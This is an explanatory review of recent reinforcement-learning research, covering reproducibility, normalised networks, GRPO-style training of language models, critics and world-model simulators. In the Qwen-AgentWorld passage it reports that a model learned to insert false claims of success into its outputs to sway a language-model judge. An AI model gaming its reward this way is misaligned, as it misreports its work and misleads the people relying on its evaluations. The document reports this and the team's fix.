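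Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built more than 50 such choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. They say that papers rarely discuss these choices, which makes it hard to tell what caused progress. The *Survey* lists observation normalisation among the choices that mattered most, and mentions a later catalogue of 37 details needed to reproduce PPO.

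*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) compares three actors trained on the same critic, whose estimates were identical in every run. The actors differed only in how they scaled the critic's values against the other term in their objective. With one weighting for all ten environments, the best mean score was 24.5 without scaling, 29.5 when the actor divided by the average size of the action values, and 49.3 when it divided by the average size of the advantages. The last of these changes takes one line of arithmetic and roughly doubled the unscaled score. Much of the benefit is that the same weighting then suits every environment, so tuning each environment separately would probably narrow the gap.

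The same change can also help one algorithm but not another. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that normalising the signals inside the network narrowed the gap between good and bad runs of PPO. For SAC, the same changes generally left the gap unchanged or widened it.

A paper that reports that algorithm A beats algorithm B has compared two programs, each with its own implementation details and amount of tuning. The result supports the idea behind A only if the two programs shared those details and were tuned comparably. Even then, another implementation may reverse the result.

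### Luck between runs

Two runs of the same program with different random seeds can also get very different scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that many published rankings are based on too few runs to tell an improvement from luck. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean.

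Suppose researchers run two identical agents three times each, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. In half of these comparisons, one agent will appear to lead by more than 0.055. With 50 runs each, that threshold falls to 0.013. If researchers publish whichever variant scored higher, they will therefore report some progress even when there is none.

BBF's interquartile mean of 1.045 is slightly above EfficientZero's 1.020, but this doesn't show that BBF plays better, because EfficientZero's score comes from only three runs per game, compared with 50 for BBF. BBF's advantage over SR-SPR, 1.05 against 0.63 with at least 30 runs each, is far too large to be luck.

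Outlier games distort the mean here too. Up'n Down alone accounts for 30% of SR-SPR's mean, which would fall from 1.27 to 0.92 without that game. The interquartile mean avoids this problem but can hide failures. BBF's interquartile mean is above 1 even though BBF scores below the human in 14 of the 26 games.

### SimbaV2: the same algorithm in a better network

At the time of Dorner's study, larger networks had contributed little to better sample efficiency. The versions of DQN in the study all used networks of the same size. BBF later used a larger network to improve sample efficiency on Atari, and by 2025 larger and better-normalised networks had become a main source of progress in simulated control as well.

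*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, an agent based on SAC, the off-policy actor-critic method from 2018. SimbaV2 addresses the tendency of network weights to grow during long training. An update of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less than a small one, so as weights grow, some layers almost stop learning while others change too fast. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in image recognition because the data keep changing as the policy improves, and the network has to keep learning from them.

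SimbaV2 fixes the sizes directly:

1. After every update, it rescales the weight vectors to length 1.
2. It also rescales the signals between layers to length 1. Separate learned factors restore whatever differences in scale the network needs.
3. It divides rewards by a running measure of how much returns vary, so that tasks with large and small rewards produce similar updates.
4. The critic predicts a distribution over returns, which is one of Rainbow's six components.

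Lee and colleagues tested it on 57 control tasks, with a million steps each and the same settings throughout. The table gives normalised scores. Every row except the last uses at most two updates per step. The "hard" tasks are seven DeepMind Control Suite tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid.

| Agent | Hard tasks | HumanoidBench | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| TD-MPC2 (plans with a model) | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
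| Simba | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| SimbaV2, eight updates per step | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Simba, the 2024 predecessor of SimbaV2, puts SAC in a larger network with normalised inputs and layers. It accounts for two-thirds of the rise from SAC to SimbaV2. The learning rule stayed nearly the same, yet SimbaV2 overtook TD-MPC2, which has a world model and a planner. TD-MPC2 is still slightly ahead on the 21 easier Control Suite tasks, at 0.89 against 0.87. The difference between Simba and SimbaV2 on the hard tasks is within the margin of error, so the evidence that SimbaV2 improves on Simba comes mostly from the other benchmarks.

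Better normalisation makes extra computation more useful. On five difficult humanoid tasks, Simba and SimbaV2 did about equally well with a critic of 0.3 million parameters, but SimbaV2 kept improving as the critic grew towards 17.8 million, after Simba had stopped. Simba also needed resets to benefit from many updates per step, as BBF does, while resets made SimbaV2 slightly worse. A version of SimbaV2 with the new critic and reward scaling but without the fixed lengths did not benefit from more updates. Across all 57 tasks, SimbaV2 scored 0.85 with a single update per step, while Simba scored 0.82 with the setting that used the most computation.

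In the ablations, more than one part contributed to the gain. Removing input normalisation lowered the overall score from 0.89 to 0.81, and replacing the distributional critic with an ordinary one lowered it to 0.85. The initial values of the learned factors hardly mattered.

Using normalisation may matter more than which kind is used. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied agents that learn corrections to an existing policy. Without normalisation in the critic, the agent failed almost completely at putting a peg into a hole, whatever the size of the corrections. It learned well with either standard layer normalisation or SimbaV2's kind, with little difference between them.

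### Networks with a thousand layers

SimbaV2 scales mainly by making its network wider. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) increased depth instead, from the two to five layers usual in simulated control to as many as 1,024. *Residual connections*, which add each block's input to its output, and layer normalisation keep such deep networks trainable.

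Their agent uses *contrastive reinforcement learning*, an actor-critic method from 2022 in which the agent learns to reach any state it receives as a goal, without demonstrations or a reward signal. The critic gets a state, an action and several possible goals, and has to identify the one that the agent really reached later in the same episode. Its loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

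where f is the critic's score and g the correct goal. If the correct goal scores 2 and three wrong ones score 0, the critic gives the correct one a probability of 71%, and training pushes this towards 100%. The actor learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it has been given.

Wang and colleagues first compared networks with 4 to 64 layers on ten tasks, measuring how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Deeper networks did two to five times as well at moving objects with a robot arm, over 20 times as well in long mazes and over 50 times as well on some humanoid tasks. The largest multiples come from very low starting points, since a 50-fold gain is possible only if the shallow agent spent at most 20 steps near its goal.

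The behaviour changed too, often abruptly once the networks reached a certain depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, but with 16 it walked. In a maze, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall in its way. The largest version had 1,024 layers in the critic but 512 in the actor, because the actor's training became unstable beyond that.

Deeper networks also needed fewer parameters than wider ones. On the three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, 8 layers of 256 units beat 4 layers of 2,048. Even a network with 32 layers of 256 units has only about 2 million parameters, compared with 35 million for the wide one.

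To find out why depth helps, the researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by a third agent. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent also used a deep network, but both did badly when it used a shallow one. Depth therefore helps an agent gather better data and learn more from it, and the improvement depends on both. This may be why depth brought little or no gain when the agent learned from a fixed dataset.

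Adding the same layers to the standard algorithms SAC and TD3 brought no improvement beyond 4 layers and made some versions worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning scales because its critic solves a classification problem, as language models do when they predict the next word. If that is right, how much a larger network helps depends on the algorithm, so the progress cannot be split into fixed shares for algorithms and computation.

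## Which algorithmic choices matter when language models are trained by reinforcement?

Laboratories also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve maths problems, write programs and use tools. Most published methods for this are derived from PPO, but since 2025 most open projects have trained without a critic. Researchers disagree about whether they should have dropped it. They have also made many smaller changes to PPO, some of which raise the model's final score while others only help it reach the same score sooner.

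### A policy over tokens

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), so it is already a policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct.

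Unlike an Atari agent, which starts with random play, the model has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents (*pretraining*). But an answer can be thousands of tokens long and still receive only a single number as its reward.

PPO uses a critic to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for removing the critic. It is typically another network about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token, because only the last token receives a reward.

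### GRPO: a group of answers instead of a critic

*DeepSeekMath* introduced *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers and std is their standard deviation.

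Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a wrong answer contains nine correct steps and one mistake, all ten steps become less likely.

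If all four answers are wrong, or all four are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy. This is common when questions are too hard or too easy. A model that solves a question 25% of the time will give four answers with the same reward in 32% of groups. With 16 answers per group and a success rate of 95%, the figure is 44%.

The group average estimates V at the start of the answer. GRPO is therefore close to REINFORCE with a baseline, plus PPO's clipped ratio and a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With 64 answers per question, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

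### DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

Other researchers had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's later results with GRPO. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that plain GRPO took a 32-billion-parameter model to only 30% on AIME 2024, a US maths competition, while DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model. A series of changes closed the gap:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
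| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace groups with identical rewards | 50 |

The first and third changes deal with answer length. By default, an answer that is cut off at the length limit counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound, which adds noise to the reward. DAPO instead applies a penalty that grows steadily between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens.

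PPO usually limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to 1.2, which holds back rare tokens. The objective gives no further incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The model soon gives nearly the same answer every time and stops exploring. To help rare tokens, DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8.

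GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. DAPO weights all tokens equally, which makes long stretches of gibberish easier to discourage.

The last change, *dynamic sampling*, keeps generating answers until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. It brought the largest gain, but the gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the one-point gain from equal token weights equals about a third of a problem.

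GSPO and CISPO, two other methods from 2025, change the way the ratio works. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token, so it keeps or clips all the answer's tokens together. CISPO never drops a token for having too high a ratio. It maximises

$$\min(\rho_t, \epsilon_{\max})\,\hat A\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and treats the first factor as a constant. Suppose earlier updates have doubled the probability of a token in the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.02. The ratio of 2 is above DAPO's limit of 1.28, so under DAPO the token no longer affects the gradient. With CISPO and a cap of 5, it still counts, with a weight of 2.

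### ScaleRL: comparing curves instead of scores

DAPO's table compares scores from one amount of training, and the ranking of methods may change with more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore compared whole training curves. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve maths problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate, which is the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. They then fitted

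$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where R_C is the pass rate after C GPU-hours and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, or asymptotic performance. C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises, so these two describe compute efficiency.

For the final recipe, the fit gave A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. The formula predicts that the model makes 50% of its total gain in the first 2,542 hours, 90% in 8,000 and 97% in 16,000, so doubling the computation from 8,000 hours adds little.

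A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, worked badly here. Fitted to the first half of the team's longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the sigmoid predicted 64.5%. The run levelled off at about 65%.

Khatri and colleagues started from a baseline similar to GRPO with DAPO's clipping and first tested changes one at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. The most striking result came from computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers during both generation and training, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The processors that generate answers and those that train the model use different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and this error affects the ratio between them. CISPO and GSPO also had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. It made little difference whether the advantages were divided by the group's standard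 deviation, the whole batch's or neither.

They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its main parts are:

- CISPO's loss, averaged so that each question counts equally.
- 32-bit precision in the last layer.
- *PipelineRL*, which sends new weights to the generating processors as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer. This reduces idle time.
- Dropping groups with identical rewards, without replacing them.
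- Retiring a question once the model has answered it correctly at least 90% of the time.
- Ending overlong reasoning by inserting a sentence that says time is up.

All of these came from earlier work. The team also ran its own versions of four published recipes, including DAPO and DeepSeek's GRPO, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit. The comparison with DAPO is imperfect because the team replaced dynamic sampling with a larger batch, though it argues that this change, if anything, slightly favored DAPO.

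### Which changes still matter in the full recipe?

Khatri and colleagues then ran a leave-one-out ablation, reverting one part of ScaleRL at a time and training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The performance ceiling barely changed. It varied by at most 0.02 across all versions, which is the margin of error the team had estimated from three identical runs.

Even 32-bit precision made little difference to the 8B model at this stage, though it had raised the baseline's ceiling by 0.09. This is probably because the baseline's DAPO-style loss is much more sensitive than CISPO to errors in the ratio. Rainbow's components overlapped in the same way. The precision fix is still worth keeping, because it helped when the team trained a larger model.

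The versions differed more in efficiency. With all ceilings set to the same value, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If the midpoints were equal too, DAPO's loss would need about 22% more computation than CISPO to reach 95% of the total gain. CISPO was also easier to tune, since caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed its ceiling. GSPO was similarly insensitive to its settings, but several of its runs collapsed partway through.

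Larger changes to the training set-up did move the ceiling of the full recipe:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| with a batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| with answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 0.710 |

In a short experiment, the larger batch and the longer answers would both look like worse choices. According to the fitted curves, training with the smaller batch achieves 90% of its total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while training with the larger batch achieves 37%. Changing the number of answers per question made little difference when the total batch size stayed the same.

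The longest run used the larger batch and lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. This is good evidence that a laboratory can test a recipe with a moderate amount of compute before committing to a long run, at least if the recipe is stable.

Scout overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the computation that the 8B model had used for reinforcement learning. That figure excludes pretraining, which takes more computation for a larger model and usually takes far more than reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much computation on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pretraining. The result is therefore most useful to someone who already has both models.

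### Does a higher score mean new abilities?

ScaleRL's curves show performance on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested models on other kinds of tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B with GRPO on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

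They also measured *coverage* with Pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. The most common result, especially in maths, was that accuracy on a single attempt (Pass@1) rose while Pass@1024 fell. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

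Reinforcement learning can improve both Pass@1 (success in a single attempt) and Pass@1024 (at least one success in 1,024 attempts) on tasks where the model rarely succeeds at first. On a planning task called BoxNet, training on maths raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues explain both results by a shift among strategies the model already has. Across Qwen's solutions to 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies could be new, but 16 samples can easily miss a rare one. The evidence fits a shift among existing strategies but doesn't rule out that the model also learned something new.

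They then compared ScaleRL's sigmoid with a simpler formula that other laboratories use, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time computation doubles:

$$R_C = R_0 + b \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here b sets the rate of improvement and C_ref is a reference amount of computation. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the model trained only on maths followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicts.

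Their theoretical analysis suggests why it is hard to choose between the two formulas. In a simplified model of how training shifts probability between strategies, both are good approximations over a limited range. A short run may therefore provide little evidence about where performance levels off, or whether it does so within reach. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for maths, so a smooth curve on the training task does not guarantee one on other tasks.

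### The case for restoring the critic

None of the recipes in the ScaleRL comparison has a critic. PPO, which does have one, struggled with long answers partly because of its usual setting for λ, which controls how far GAE relies on the critic. With λ = 0.95, the weight on the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, to about 0.6% after a hundred tokens and practically zero after a thousand. The training signal for early tokens then comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates, which are poor at the start of training.

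*VC-PPO* (2025) addresses this in two ways. It trains the critic on the starting model's answers before the policy begins to change, and it trains the critic towards full returns, with λ = 1, whatever λ the actor uses. *VAPO* (2025) adds several of DAPO's changes and adjusts the actor's λ to the length H of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With α = 0.5 and a 4,000-token answer, λ is 0.9995, and the final reward still has a weight of about 14% at the first token. Khatri and colleagues report that VAPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO in tests by VAPO's developers.

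Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary critics have a deeper problem because they must judge a partial solution in one pass through the network. Complexity theory suggests that this may be too little computation for some value functions, however large the network. The researchers trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would solve a problem when continuing from a partial solution. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied a lot between random seeds.

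The critic GenAC writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its errors were smaller and shrank as the model grew. It also receives the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. This dependence may explain why GPT-5, a much stronger model, was a worse critic without special training.

On six maths benchmarks, GenAC averaged 51.9%, VC-PPO 50.4% and GRPO 50.2%. Most of GenAC's lead over VC-PPO comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have only 70 problems, although GenAC also scored higher in repeated runs. Each training iteration takes 2.1 times as much compute as with standard PPO, which seems a lot for a 1.5-point gain on short maths problems.

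### The answer depends on the batch

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026) is the most useful comparison of PPO and GRPO so far. It gave both methods the same objective and changed only how they estimate the advantage. The study varied the number of answers per update across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. One language-model task was single-answer maths with a 3B model. In the other, a 4B model worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. The table gives average benchmark scores, with PPO at α = 0.5.

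| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

The critic helps only when the batch is small. More answers per batch average out GRPO's noise but not a critic's systematic errors, which is the usual trade-off between bias and variance. In maths, PPO with α = 0.1, which relies heavily on the critic, fell behind GRPO at 1,024 answers and stayed behind.

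Wei and colleagues describe the trade-off by how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine between the two is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where ν measures the noise and c is the best alignment the method can reach with unlimited data. Bootstrapping usually lowers ν but also lowers c. For GRPO without division by the standard deviation, c is 1. On a simulated running robot, its ν was 144 for episodes of 5 steps and 4,032 for episodes of 200. With 1,024 episodes per update, that gives a cosine of 0.94 for the short task and 0.45 for the long one. The longer the task, the larger the batch GRPO needs.

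In the terminal task, PPO with 128 answers per update did as well as GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 spent training the critic in advance, but several runs can share that critic. At 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computation.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the critic could see the hidden tests that graded the task. In maths, hiding such information from the critic made little difference, but nobody has checked this for the terminal task.

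These results also suggest that ScaleRL lost little by leaving out the critic. It used batches of 768 to 2,048 answers to maths problems, roughly the range where GRPO caught up in Wei's experiments, although ScaleRL's answers were longer and its models larger.

### Longer tasks

An agent that uses tools may take dozens of turns, and each episode takes so much time and compute to generate that large batches are less practical. Several research groups have therefore returned to critics for such tasks. In *CAPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a critic that estimates a value before each action, such as a search query, rather than before each token, because the environment changes only when an action is complete. All the tokens in an action receive the same advantage. They report better results than other common methods in answering multi-step questions, searching for academic papers and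 playing text-based games. *SAPO* (2026) uses one model for both the policy and the values, which reduces the resources a critic needs and also removes the need for groups of answers.

Long tasks cause problems that a better advantage estimate does not solve. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents with more than 75 rounds of tool use and found that extending a standard recipe was inefficient. Early in training, long episodes wasted compute because the agent could not yet make good use of them. Later, its policy could lose randomness and stop improving too soon. The paper's recipe first trains the agent to imitate a stronger model on the agent's own attempts, then lengthens the episodes step by step, and intervenes when the policy's entropy falls too far.

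There is less evidence on how performance scales with computation in these tasks than in maths. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, which found that a longer task changes the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent. If that holds for language-model agents, a longer task needs more computation by some constant factor, but extra computation still improves performance at the same proportional rate.

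Model size matters here too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to plan trips using tools. Larger models did better with every reward design tested. Moving from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate by 15.8 percentage points with one design, but the size of the gain depended on the design.

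## Do language-model agents and robots gain from world models?

None of the recipes above for training language models includes a world model, but one could help such agents in three ways. First, it can stand in for the environment during training, as in Dreamer. In the toy environment, the agent would practise inside a simulated copy of S and M. Second, the agent can consult the model before each decision, as MuZero does, and predict what waiting leads to each time it reaches S. Third, the policy may hold knowledge of the world in its own weights, with no separate model, so that the agent waits because training has made waiting likely.

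### A language model that simulates the environment

When an agent types commands into a computer, the next observation is mostly text, so a language model can try to predict it. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained two models to do this, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. They cover seven domains: terminals, software engineering, web search, Android phones, websites, desktop operating systems, and MCP, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. For phones, websites, and desktops, the models work with a text description of the screen instead of an image.

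The models learned from more than 10 million recorded trajectories of real interaction, in three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on recorded interactions and on documents about fields such as law and medicine. The loss mostly skips turns in which a tool merely repeats its input.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples that reason about what will happen before predicting it.
3. Reinforcement learning with GSPO. A language-model judge supplies nine-tenths of the reward, and programs that check the prediction supply the rest.

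The judge was easily swayed by claims of success in the model's predictions. During training, the model learned to insert such claims, for example that the operation had succeeded with every field correct. The team then made the judge require exact matches wherever the right output is fixed, and relied on the programs as a check that these claims could not influence.

To measure accuracy, the team built a benchmark of 2,170 predictions taken from real runs by strong agents. A judge scores each prediction from 0 to 100 by comparing it with what the real environment returned.

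| Model | Average over seven domains |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 47.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 |

The lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point on the team's own benchmark. The gains over the same models without this training are much better evidence that the training works. Every model did worst at imitating a search engine, where the top score was only 37.8.

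### Does practice in the simulator help in real environments?

A simulator is useful for training only if the agent improves outside it. The Qwen Team trained 35B agents inside the larger model and tested them on outside benchmarks. Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench contain everyday computer tasks, such as sorting email and managing files. Tool Decathlon and MCPMark test long sequences of tool calls. In WideSearch, the agent fills in tables from the web, and its score combines the share of its entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found.

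| Benchmark | Before | After simulated training | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.7, with an ordinary language model as the simulator |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 | 47.8, with the same ordinary model |
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 | 31.5, without control instructions |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 | 24.6, without control instructions |
| WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 | 45.6, training with a live search engine |

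The first two rows show that simulator quality matters. The agent hardly improved when Qwen3.6-Plus, which had no world-model training, simulated the environment.

The tool-use results depend on *control instructions*, which tell the simulator how to respond at each turn. They make it inject errors and withhold intermediate results, but they also specify the final state that counts as success. The team derived the simulated tasks from cases that stronger agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, had already solved in the real environment. The improvement could therefore come from the obstacles or from the extra information about how the real tools behave, and the experiment does not separate the two. Either way, the simulator needed a good deal of real experience to be useful.

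For WideSearch, the team invented 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows. In one example, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the simulator generates search results consistent with that. An agent has to search because it cannot answer questions about a fictional world from memory.

Simulated training surprisingly beat practice with a live search engine, though probably not because of the simulator's accuracy. The team had instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of the summaries on the results page. The agent responded by opening more pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0, while the agent with the live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5. A program that shortened a real search engine's summaries might teach the same habit. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps on one benchmark. For the 397B agent, simulated training produced a much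 smaller gain, raising the score from 70.1 to 74.0.

### Robots that practise inside a video model

The case for simulation is stronger in robotics, because someone has to watch each real attempt and put the objects back afterwards. Many robots now run on a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. VLAs mostly learn by imitating people, so a robot that gets into a situation the demonstrations didn't cover may be unable to recover.

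Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, improved a VLA called π0.5 by reinforcement learning inside a learned model. Their world model has two parts. A video model predicts what the cameras will see during a short sequence of movements, and a value model estimates from each image how close the task is to completion. The advantage of a sequence of H movements is the average predicted value minus the current one:

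$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

If the current image has a value of 0.40 and the predicted images average 0.46, the advantage is +0.06. The policy can learn from this advantage without the model predicting the whole task. RISE predicts at most two sequences in a row from each recorded state, because video models' errors accumulate.

Yang and colleagues tested the result on a real two-armed robot, which had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack a backpack and close a box. The table gives success rates in per cent.

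| Method | Bricks | Backpack | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, imitation only | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| π0.5 with PPO | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| RECAP | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| RISE | 85 | 85 | 95 |

RECAP also trains a VLA on actions labelled with advantages, but it learns from recorded attempts rather than imagined ones. It originally used a newer, proprietary VLA, so Yang and colleagues had to apply it to π0.5 instead. It may do better with the original VLA.

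All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per task. If so, RISE succeeded in 53 of 60 attempts and RECAP in 30 of them, a difference far too large to be luck. The rates for single tasks are less certain. For example, the full system sorted bricks successfully in 85% of attempts in the main results but 70% in the ablations, which would be a difference of three attempts out of 20.

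The ablations are also good evidence that the imagined data itself helped, because the rest of the method stayed the same. Without imagined data, the success rate on bricks was 35%. It rose to 40% when the policy tried new actions in the model, and to 70% when it could also continue from the imagined states.

RISE still needed real recordings. In another test, the success rate was 50% when they made up 60% of the training data, but 5% when they made up 10%. RISE also replaces robot time with computation. Its video model needed about seven days of pretraining on 16 graphics processors, then about three days on eight processors to adapt to specific tasks.

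Larger savings appear in simulation. *AcceRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a world model improved sample efficiency up to 200-fold on LIBERO-Spatial, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. But that figure counts only the interaction during reinforcement learning, not the 1,000 trajectories used to pretrain the world model, and it doesn't directly measure success on a physical robot.

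### Genie 4 as a source of training worlds

RISE's video model covers a few tasks. A more ambitious idea is to generate a new world for every training episode from a written description. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 can generate such worlds. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) introduced it on 27 October as a real-time simulator with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. A user can move through the scene and change the weather or add characters with further text.

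Google DeepMind's product page for *Genie 4* suggests that agents such as SIMA could in future learn new skills in its worlds. SIMA's current version, which the company introduced in *SIMA 2* (2025), uses Gemini models to act in 3D virtual worlds. Google DeepMind has demonstrated the quality of Genie 4's video, but it gives no success rates for an agent trained in Genie 4 and so has not shown a gain in any agent's ability. To show one, it would have to train the same agent with and without Genie's worlds, then test both somewhere else, as Yang and colleagues did with a real robot.

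Genie 4's limits matter more for training agents than for casual use. It supports about a minute of continuous interaction, which is too short for a task like finding diamonds in Minecraft. Details and objects can drift during a session, and interactions between several independent characters remain difficult to simulate. It also generates pictures and sound but not rewards, so training would need a separate way to measure success, such as RISE's value model.

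Session length has not obviously improved either. Genie 3, the previous version, produced worlds that stayed consistent for "multiple minutes", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

In an early robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan, and Genie 4 takes the steps as captions and generates video of a robot carrying them out. Even a convincing video doesn't show which motor commands would produce the robot's movements, or whether those commands would work. RISE's video model instead predicts the results of specific movements, which a policy needs in order to learn.

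### An agent that pictures the result before it acts

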